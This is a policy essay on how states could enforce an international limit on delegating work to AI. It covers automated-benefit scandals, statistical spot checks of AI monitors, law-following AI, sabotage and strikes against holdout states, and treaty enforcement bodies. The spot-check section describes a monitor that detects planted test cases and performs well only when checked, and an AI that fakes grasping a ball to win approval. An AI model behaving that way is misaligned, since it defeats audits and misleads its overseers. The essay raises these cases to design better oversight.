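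The system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period under review. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that they had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. As in Michigan, anyone who failed to explain the discrepancy owed the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) concluded that ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, since many people on benefits have irregular work.

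The method had no legal basis even when someone did owe money, so an error rate would understate what went wrong. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had kept using the method despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against it. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

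The government promised to refund what it had collected and agreed to a A$112 million settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

Australia already had an outside body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, to check the department. Canberra Daily reports that an anti-corruption inquiry later found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The inquiry did not refer the case to prosecutors. An agency can mislead an overseer that relies on the agency's own account, whether or not the agency uses AI.

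In the Netherlands, software chose whom to investigate and tax officials did the audits, but the results were still disastrous. The tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk of error. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found racial profiling in the algorithm's design. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The University of Antwerp puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000, which parents had to pay in one payment.

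The Dutch algorithm's own error rate is hard to isolate because officials made the decisions that followed. Amnesty International describes the algorithm as a small but important part of a scandal that also involved strict rules and merciless debt collection. Even a perfectly fair algorithm would have sent some families into that system.

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and parents later became entitled to at least €30,000 each. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefit data. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second fine, equal to about €14 per person, over a list of 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

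An enforcer of a delegation cap could easily repeat some of these mistakes. It might send a questionnaire about the parts manufacturer's purchasing to a buyer who had been replaced by the software, and then treat the firm's silence as an admission of guilt. The law should require an official to contact the firm and investigate before the enforcer collects any money.

### Ending the chain of monitors with spot checks

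People can check the final monitor themselves, because they need to investigate only a sample of its decisions. Suppose inspectors choose *n* decisions at random, investigate each one from scratch and find no errors. If the monitor's true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor's error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 decisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample of about 300 with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. The required sample sizes are nearly the same whether the monitor has made 40,000 decisions or 40 million. If each check takes an inspector five days, seven inspectors can complete 300 in a year.

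Michigan would have needed far fewer checks. When 85% of findings are wrong, the chance that three chosen at random are all correct is 0.15³, or about 0.3%, so checking three would almost certainly have exposed an error. But the checks have to be independent. An official who reapplied Michigan's logic trees or repeated Australia's income averaging would have confirmed the computer's mistakes.

A monitor can also miss a large share of violators even when its error rate among cleared firms is below 1%. Suppose 20,000 of the million firms are violators and the monitor misses half of them. Those 10,000 make up only about 1% of the firms it clears, so finding no violators in a random sample of 300 cleared firms would barely rule out such a monitor. Sampling is even worse at finding a rare but deliberate error. If someone had altered the monitor to ignore one firm, 300 random checks among a million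 firms would have a 0.03% chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore check the largest firms, and any with close political connections, separately from the random sample.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If it can recognise planted test cases and handles only those carefully, it could make mistakes in 10% of ordinary cases and still pass every test. Tallinn and Ngo describe an AI that a person rewarded for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. A monitor trained on inspectors' approval could similarly learn to write convincing reports rather than accurate ones. Evaluations in 2026 found gaps in AI monitoring.

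Inspectors can reduce this problem by sampling real decisions that the monitor has already made, using records it cannot alter. The monitor then can't predict which cases they will check. These checks still provide little evidence of how it will behave after a software update or in a new situation, so they have to continue for as long as the monitor is in use.

### What an AI monitor could do better than an inspector

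A human inspector who opens a firm's records will also see material unrelated to the limit, such as prices and job applications, and can remember or sell it. An AI monitor could examine the same records on the firm's premises and report only whether it found a breach. This seems the strongest argument for using AI, because it could reduce the intrusion for the great majority of firms that comply.

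The protection would be weaker for firms that the monitor flags, since an accused firm has to see the evidence and an investigator has to examine it. Whoever controls the software could also remove the protection by sending an update that makes the monitor search for union organisers or a journalist's sources, and firms might not notice. An outside body should therefore approve each update and confirm that the approved version is the one running.

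AI monitors may also be easier to inspect than people. An auditor can run the same case twice, changing only the owner's nationality, and see whether the result changes. Caputo notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain than people, and that they are easier to correct once someone finds a fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

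Inspection helps only if someone acts on the findings. Michigan's logic trees were simple enough for officials to read, but the head of the agency's policy unit testified that nobody had listened when he advised against the fraud rules. Modern AI is much harder to read. Publishing the rules would also help violators avoid detection, so the enforcer might have to show some of them only to independent auditors.

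The most ambitious proposal is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the central proposal: such agents should refuse to act illegally even when doing so would serve the people they work for. It builds on the law governing human agents, who must still obey the law when acting for someone else.

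O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that it is essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them government power. A law-following monitor would refuse to search for union organisers if the law let it search only for unsanctioned automation. A similar system might have refused to issue Robodebts by 2017 at the latest, because in the court's view the scheme was certainly clearly unlawful by then. Tallinn and Ngo think an AI should not act against its principals' explicit instructions, but may sometimes decline to carry out illegal or unethical ones. A monitor that could only refuse would be much less dangerous than one that could punish officials on its own initiative.

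But the law is often unclear. Michigan's agency and the Department of Labor disagreed about whether federal rules allowed automated fraud findings at all, and an AI would have had to choose between their interpretations. Whoever trained it to interpret the law would have great influence over what the government could do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that lawmakers did not design them for the combined effects of small actions by billions of AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* also questions whether the proposal is technically feasible, and a system that followed the law only when it expected to be checked would not be a safeguard.

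Even an AI monitor that reliably followed the law would offer little protection against a government that could change the law. It would be more useful against officials who exceed their powers in a country with independent courts, provided those officials could not replace the model. When a human official refuses an unlawful order, the government has to find someone else willing to carry it out, and the official may tell the public. A government that controls an AI monitor could retrain it until it complied, and few people would need to know.

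## Coercing states that refuse to join

Auditors, AI providers' records and AI monitors work only where a government allows them, and a holdout state can refuse. The states that accept a limit on AI delegation would then have to persuade the holdout to join, penalize it for refusing, or destroy the computers it relies on.

| Step | What it needs in order to work | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | An offer the state values more than unrestricted AI | The state keeps building while it talks |
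| Sanctions | Cooperation from the state's main trading partners | Hardship for ordinary people, and a state that learns to do without imports |
| Sabotage | Secret access to the computers or their suppliers | Retaliation, or damage that spreads to other countries |
| Strikes | The location of equipment that the state can't quickly replace | Deaths, a wider war and the end of inspections |

It is hard to persuade states to join through diplomacy, because a holdout gains most when everyone else complies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a state with a large and lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That offer might persuade a small country with no advanced chips, but not one that already has plenty.

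The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 twentieth-century sanctions cases at least partly successful. But the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 115 cases from an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five as clear successes. Trade restrictions can also speed up the search for substitutes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that the Chinese firm SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls.

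Slow measures are still better suited to delegation than to a race for superintelligence. In the earlier example, a holdout with a fifth of world output took about 15 years to reach half. That leaves time for sanctions to work, or for negotiators to try again under a new government.

### When the draft treaty allows force

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be a member, a state that never joined or a private group. Members may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

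The draft also limits what an attacker may do. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publish a statement that identifies the targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action.

A state may withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, it remains a lawful target under the treaty. Scher and colleagues also mention a less violent option, in which the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters that can permanently shut them down. The switches would work only on a state that had agreed to them.

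Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat explicitly makes it more effective and lets the treaty restrict its use. This seems better than leaving it unstated, but the restrictions have large gaps. The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind non-members, which are among the most likely targets. The draft doesn't say how strong "credible evidence" must be, and an attacker could act before anyone else assesses it. Because Scher and colleagues think AI threats can develop very quickly, an attacker could describe almost any case as an emergency. They base the clause partly on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would extend it only to imminent attacks.

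### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance through AI. Expecting sabotage, no power would start one. The responses would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. To keep the arrangement stable, states would tell each other what they could not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and learn to recognise and spare sites that only run consumer services.

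Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to act, because AI improves gradually, without a signal as clear as a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would decide that American progress had gone too far. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether states could see a rival approaching superintelligence.

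In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that fully automated AI research is a usable trigger, and that most projections give rivals months or years to respond. They add that threats can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The comparison with the grid is weak, because a blackout is sudden and the victim notices it at home, while research becomes automated gradually inside another country's laboratories. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state that waits for fully automated research has almost no margin for error. To avoid this, a state would act earlier, when a rival builds advanced chip factories or concentrates computing power. These steps are easier to see than automated research, but acting on them would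 also threaten many projects that nobody intends to use for superintelligence.

Targets could also be hard to find or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to spread training across sites, move it underground or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's leading data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. This is a good answer for the largest sites, but it weakens as the computing needed for a given capability falls. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

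Even successful sabotage may only cause delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept developing AI, though more slowly. A state that expects only delay has little reason to stop voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival that continued anyway would reveal hostile intentions, which could justify stronger measures.

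Those stronger measures could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might accept American dominance rather than risk an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests instead that a state that feared for its survival might risk nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit in advance to punishing any attack on its AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions. If rivals made similar commitments, each would be threatening to sabotage the others' AI infrastructure while also threatening to punish sabotage of its own.

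*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide to a race to superintelligence. Waiting is fairly safe in a nuclear standoff because a country that is attacked can still retaliate, but a country that loses the race to superintelligence may have no second chance, so each side has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since the sabotage itself stops the project, and that the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM.

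The critics' objections may not stop rivals from attacking each other's projects, but they still matter to governments that could choose a treaty instead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### Why force suits a training ban better than a delegation cap

A large training run may need tens of thousands of chips working closely together. If an attacker destroys the site, the run stops, and the developer has to find replacement chips and somewhere to put them. Delegated work doesn't depend on any one site. The parts manufacturer's purchasing agent could move to another data centre in minutes, or run on a small cluster in the manufacturer's building.

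Attacking large data centres would not be a practical way to enforce a cap, even if most inference also takes place in them. Such attacks could still do great damage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers clusters that train and serve military AI plausible targets, and expects some operations to aim at damaging an economy or a particular industry.

If a holdout ran its delegated work in 50 data centres of equal size, destroying ten would remove 20% of its capacity, and operators would drop the least valuable work first. Destroying 25 would halve its capacity. If capacity then grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the whole world, the holdout would recover in under six months. A state cut off from imported chips would take longer, but its firms might rent computing in a third country, which the enforcer would then have to threaten too.

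The same data centres would probably serve hospitals, banks and water companies. A country that had delegated more work would have fewer trained people able to take over when the computers failed, so strikes would hurt civilians most in the countries that had broken the limit furthest. MIRI distinguishes between deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm to outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeds. Bombing training sites can be denial, but bombing an economy's inference capacity is mostly punishment, which MIRI regards as much more likely to escalate.

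An army or ministry that delegated its decisions to AI might be a partial exception, since it could rely on a few secure sites. But attacking a military command system is especially likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept that sabotage has limits, since they treat the gradual erosion of human control as a separate danger and propose other remedies for it. A government should therefore not assume that the case for bombing a superintelligence project also justifies bombing a country that automates its office work.

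### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Supporters of the attack argue that it closed off Iraq's route to plutonium, and that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq to switch to enriching uranium, a slower method, so it may have delayed a bomb while making Iraq more determined to build one. Inspectors did not discover the full extent of the new programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

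In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign as a precedent for their clause on force. However, the inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

During that gap, American intelligence agencies became much too confident. In October 2002 they reported with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Inspectors returned the next month and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

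Iraq destroyed many of its weapons secretly and without full records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think Iraq might still have them. A state that secretly dismantled a banned chip cluster could also struggle to prove it had done so.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never opened to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

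Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the attacks. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) says a stockpile of 441 kg of uranium is also in question. By the IAEA's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Iran has rejected proposals to send its enriched uranium abroad, and President Trump says no nuclear deal is needed.

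The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know much less about what it still has. Force doesn't always have this result, since Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But an enforcer that bombs a country should expect to lose its inspectors there, and AI chips are easier to move and hide than a reactor.

### How sure an enforcer should be

No number of inspections can prove that a state has no forbidden sites, though finding one proves that it is cheating. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

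Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. Moscow also had reason to worry that inspectors would spy. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The two countries later carried out more than a thousand of them.

Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. All members of the Executive Council must agree to each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Twenty inspections may be enough to check a few large suspected data centres. But in the earlier example, searching electricity records for small sites left 10,100 premises to check, which would take about 500 years at that rate.

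A state's refusal to allow an inspection is some evidence that it is cheating, but often not much. Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that 90% of cheating states would refuse an inspection, as would 45% of innocent states, which fear spies. A refusal then doubles the odds of cheating from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability to only 33%.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a state is cheating, *s* the chance that a strike would stop it, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *K* the expected cost of the strike, including the risk of war. The strike does more good than harm only if

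*p* > *K* / (*s* × *H*)

If a superintelligence project would do ten times as much harm as the strike, and the strike has an even chance of stopping it, *p* has to exceed 20% for the strike to be justified. If stopping excess delegation would prevent only twice the harm of the strike, and the strike has a 20% chance of success, the threshold is 250%, so even complete certainty would not justify an attack. This matters for states that openly refuse to join, since nobody doubts that they reject the limit.

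The formula is dangerous if an enforcer relies on it alone. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake can make *H* so large that the formula justifies a war on a 1% suspicion. It also leaves out what happens to the agreement after a mistaken attack, when other states learn that obeying the rules won't protect them. An enforcer should therefore set a minimum level of certainty that doesn't fall as the feared harm rises.

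About 95% certainty seems a reasonable minimum for a strike. If the enforcer's estimates were accurate, at most one strike in 20 would hit an innocent state, compared with as many as one in five at 80%. The agencies that were wrong about Iraq also had high confidence, so people who did not collect the evidence should make the final estimate. They should have physical evidence or several independent sources, and should not count a refusal to admit inspectors as proof. Sanctions that the enforcer can quickly reverse could require less certainty.

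## Choosing between one dominant state and a multilateral enforcer

Someone has to judge the evidence against a suspected state and decide how to respond. One government could do this alone if it were strong enough, or the United States and China could do it together. A treaty organisation could send inspectors and leave punishment to its members. A stronger organisation could also impose penalties that no member could veto.

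In the table, legitimacy means states accept decisions, even those that go against them. Capture means the enforcer starts to serve one member or interest group. The ratings are rough judgements based on a few cases that did not involve AI.

| Enforcer | Speed | Information | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | Does it bind itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Days | Good intelligence that others may not believe | Low | Low, since its own leaders and firms can steer it | Only if it chooses to |
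| United States and China | Days if they agree, never if they don't | Two intelligence services and shared inspectors | Low among other states | Moderate while they remain rivals | No, if each can block a case against itself |
| Treaty body with inspectors | Months or years | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | High | Moderate, but large payers have leverage | On paper |
| Body with penalties and no veto | Weeks or months | Same as a treaty body | High until it punishes a great power | Depends on who commands a majority | Yes, if anyone will carry out the penalties |

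### The case for one dominant state

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Before 1914 Britain had kept its market open to foreign goods and lent money in crises. By 1929 Britain could no longer do this, and the United States, which could, raised its tariffs instead. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one country to stabilise it. Political scientists extended the idea to other kinds of international order and called it hegemonic stability theory.

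Suppose enforcing a limit on AI costs 30 a year and is worth 100 to the world. A state that receives 40 of that benefit will pay for enforcement by itself, but if no state receives more than 25, no state will pay for it alone.

Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a small group of states can do the same job as one dominant state. Two states that each receive 25 could split the cost and both come out 10 ahead, and each would soon notice if the other stopped paying. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that institutions built by a dominant state can outlast its dominance because they help governments find out what others are doing.

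A dominant state can act fast, as the Commerce Department did when it took Anthropic's new models offline worldwide with a single letter. But no state seems dominant enough in AI to police all the others. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American control of chips and models gives Washington more leverage over smaller countries than over China.

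Kindleberger's stabiliser also bears a cost for everyone's benefit, whereas a state that enforced a limit on AI delegation could gain by exempting itself. If it automated its own army and industry while stopping others from doing so, the limit would increase its lead over them.

Other states might not trust the dominant state's evidence either. Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the agency reported that the documents were forged. A government that both collects the evidence and punishes violations has no outside agency to correct its evidence.

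### Why a strong state might accept limits

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war has reason to accept rules on its own power because its lead won't last. It gives up winning every dispute now in return for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. Weaker states agree because the rules make it harder for the leader to bully or abandon them. The leader then spends less on forcing them to comply, and they have less reason to unite against it. One of Ikenberry's main examples is the United States after 1945, which gave its allies a say in the institutions it built.

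The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The winner may raise tariffs against a loser that doesn't comply. In 2003 the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs, faced European retaliation and withdrew the tariffs. But it later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a state that loses a case can escape the ruling by appealing.

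Critics such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions can restrain a powerful state that wants to escape them, and the WTO's history partly supports this view. But the United States complied with a WTO ruling in 2003, when it could have refused. For a country that leads in AI, Ikenberry's argument is strongest while the lead looks small and temporary, because a government that expected AI to make its lead permanent would see no need to insure against becoming weaker later.

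### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this choice in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of advisers to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium supplies and own the plants that could make bomb material. Governments and firms could do safer work under licence. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because the same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have had to guess which a government intended. Under the proposal, a government that ran its own secret uranium mine would have broken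 the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants of their own and some warning of the danger. The report left open how states should punish a violator.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

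Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Countries friendly to the United States held a majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether to punish it. Foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country and learned where its industry was. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs, and even after it gave them up, its scientists would have known how to make more. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb and might have refused on any terms.

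At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Acheson thought that Baruch's penalties added nothing to the plan and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. That seems right. Without a veto, an organisation can lawfully decide to punish a great power, but doing so could still mean a war that other members would refuse to fight. Penalties that no member can veto are more useful against a medium-sized state, or where the organisation already holds a member's money.

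The report's idea about ownership works better for chips than for delegation. Inspectors can treat an undeclared chip cluster as a violation whatever its purpose, just as they could a secret uranium mine. But an international body that owned every chip would still not know who makes a firm's decisions.

### What vetoes did to nuclear enforcement

The IAEA, founded in 1957, can inspect but has little power to punish. Its inspectors report a suspected breach through the agency's head to a Board of Governors of 35 states. The Board can vote by majority to find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the sanctions.

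| State | Year the Board reported it | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1993, and again in 2003 | Urged it to comply in 1993, but imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after its first nuclear test |
| Iran | 2006 | Imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010 |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

Russia and China had voted against reporting Syria to the Council, so the Council was unlikely to act. Later vetoes weakened enforcement against North Korea. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions that the other 13 members supported. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on breaches of the existing sanctions, so the UN lost a main source of information about those breaches.

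The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and none could use its veto to stop the sanctions returning. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step unlawful and refused to recognise it, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

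### Inspections that nobody requests

On paper, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger right of inspection. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

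The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions in countries including Syria, Britain and Ukraine. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", two years after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Many governments are also unprepared to receive inspectors at short notice. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for them.

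A 2026 case suggests that governments are still reluctant to demand an investigation. Five European states accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin, and Germany (2026) told the OPCW's council that Russia had a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme. Yet in March the five asked Russia only for clarification. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied eight days later and that France wrote again in May. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) had already urged member states to push for an investigation inside Russia. The OPCW's staff can't open one themselves, as its head reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

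Accusers have good reasons not to request an inspection. One that finds nothing can make a guilty state look innocent. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Marc-Michael Blum argues that the toxin probably came from an ordinary laboratory, and that Russia could easily remove any traces before inspectors arrived. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its evidence, and the accused may demand an inspection in return.

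These reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI, because a state can wipe a server faster than it can clean a laboratory. A treaty on AI should therefore include a yearly quota of random inspections that no government has to request.

Even a body with strong legal powers depends on its members for money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The shortfall of about €21 million is tiny for the American government, but the OPCW planned to pause its operations in December and might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

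States under suspicion can also sit on the body that judges them. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the OPCW's council is examining claims that Sudan's army used chemical weapons. Sudan holds one of the council's 41 seats until May 2027. A single vote can't do much harm on a council that size, but a smaller council would be more vulnerable.

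### A council of two

The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections, and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the system. Both members would have to agree to every active decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

The arrangement has advantages. No limit on advanced AI would work without these two states, and two governments can revise a rule faster than 190 can. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each state would also run its own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. As rivals, they would have a strong reason to look for each other's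 violations.

But finding a violation might have no consequences. The United States could refuse inspections on its own territory and block both a formal finding that it had broken the treaty and any call for sanctions. China could then complain publicly, withdraw, or use the treaty's clause on force. The council also could not condemn an improper American strike without American consent. Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but either of the council's two members could stop an inspection under their draft, whereas stopping an OPCW inspection takes 31 of 41 council members.

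Other states would have far less influence. They could raise concerns, request inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council could invite some of them to its discussions or add them as full members. But amendments would take effect once the council agreed, whether or not the other states did. A French company that wanted to train a model above the monitoring threshold would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The two governments would also receive all the information the technical body collected about French companies.

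Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty serves their interests, and leave the council's final membership to negotiation. Only the council's members would pay for the regular budget. If either founding member withheld its share, as the United States has done at the OPCW, the inspectorate could lose much of its funding.

The design would be better if a council member could not vote on its own case, and if inspections went ahead unless a large majority objected. The United States and China might refuse those terms, much as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan's. Even with the veto, two rivals watching each other seem safer than one state acting alone. The greater risk is that the two would agree to ignore each other's delegation while enforcing the cap on everyone else.

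### Where the two governments stand

President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but said AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". An international cap on delegation would be unacceptable to him on either version, but opposition to "globalist" rules would leave room for strict national ones, whereas opposition to "robust" rules might not.

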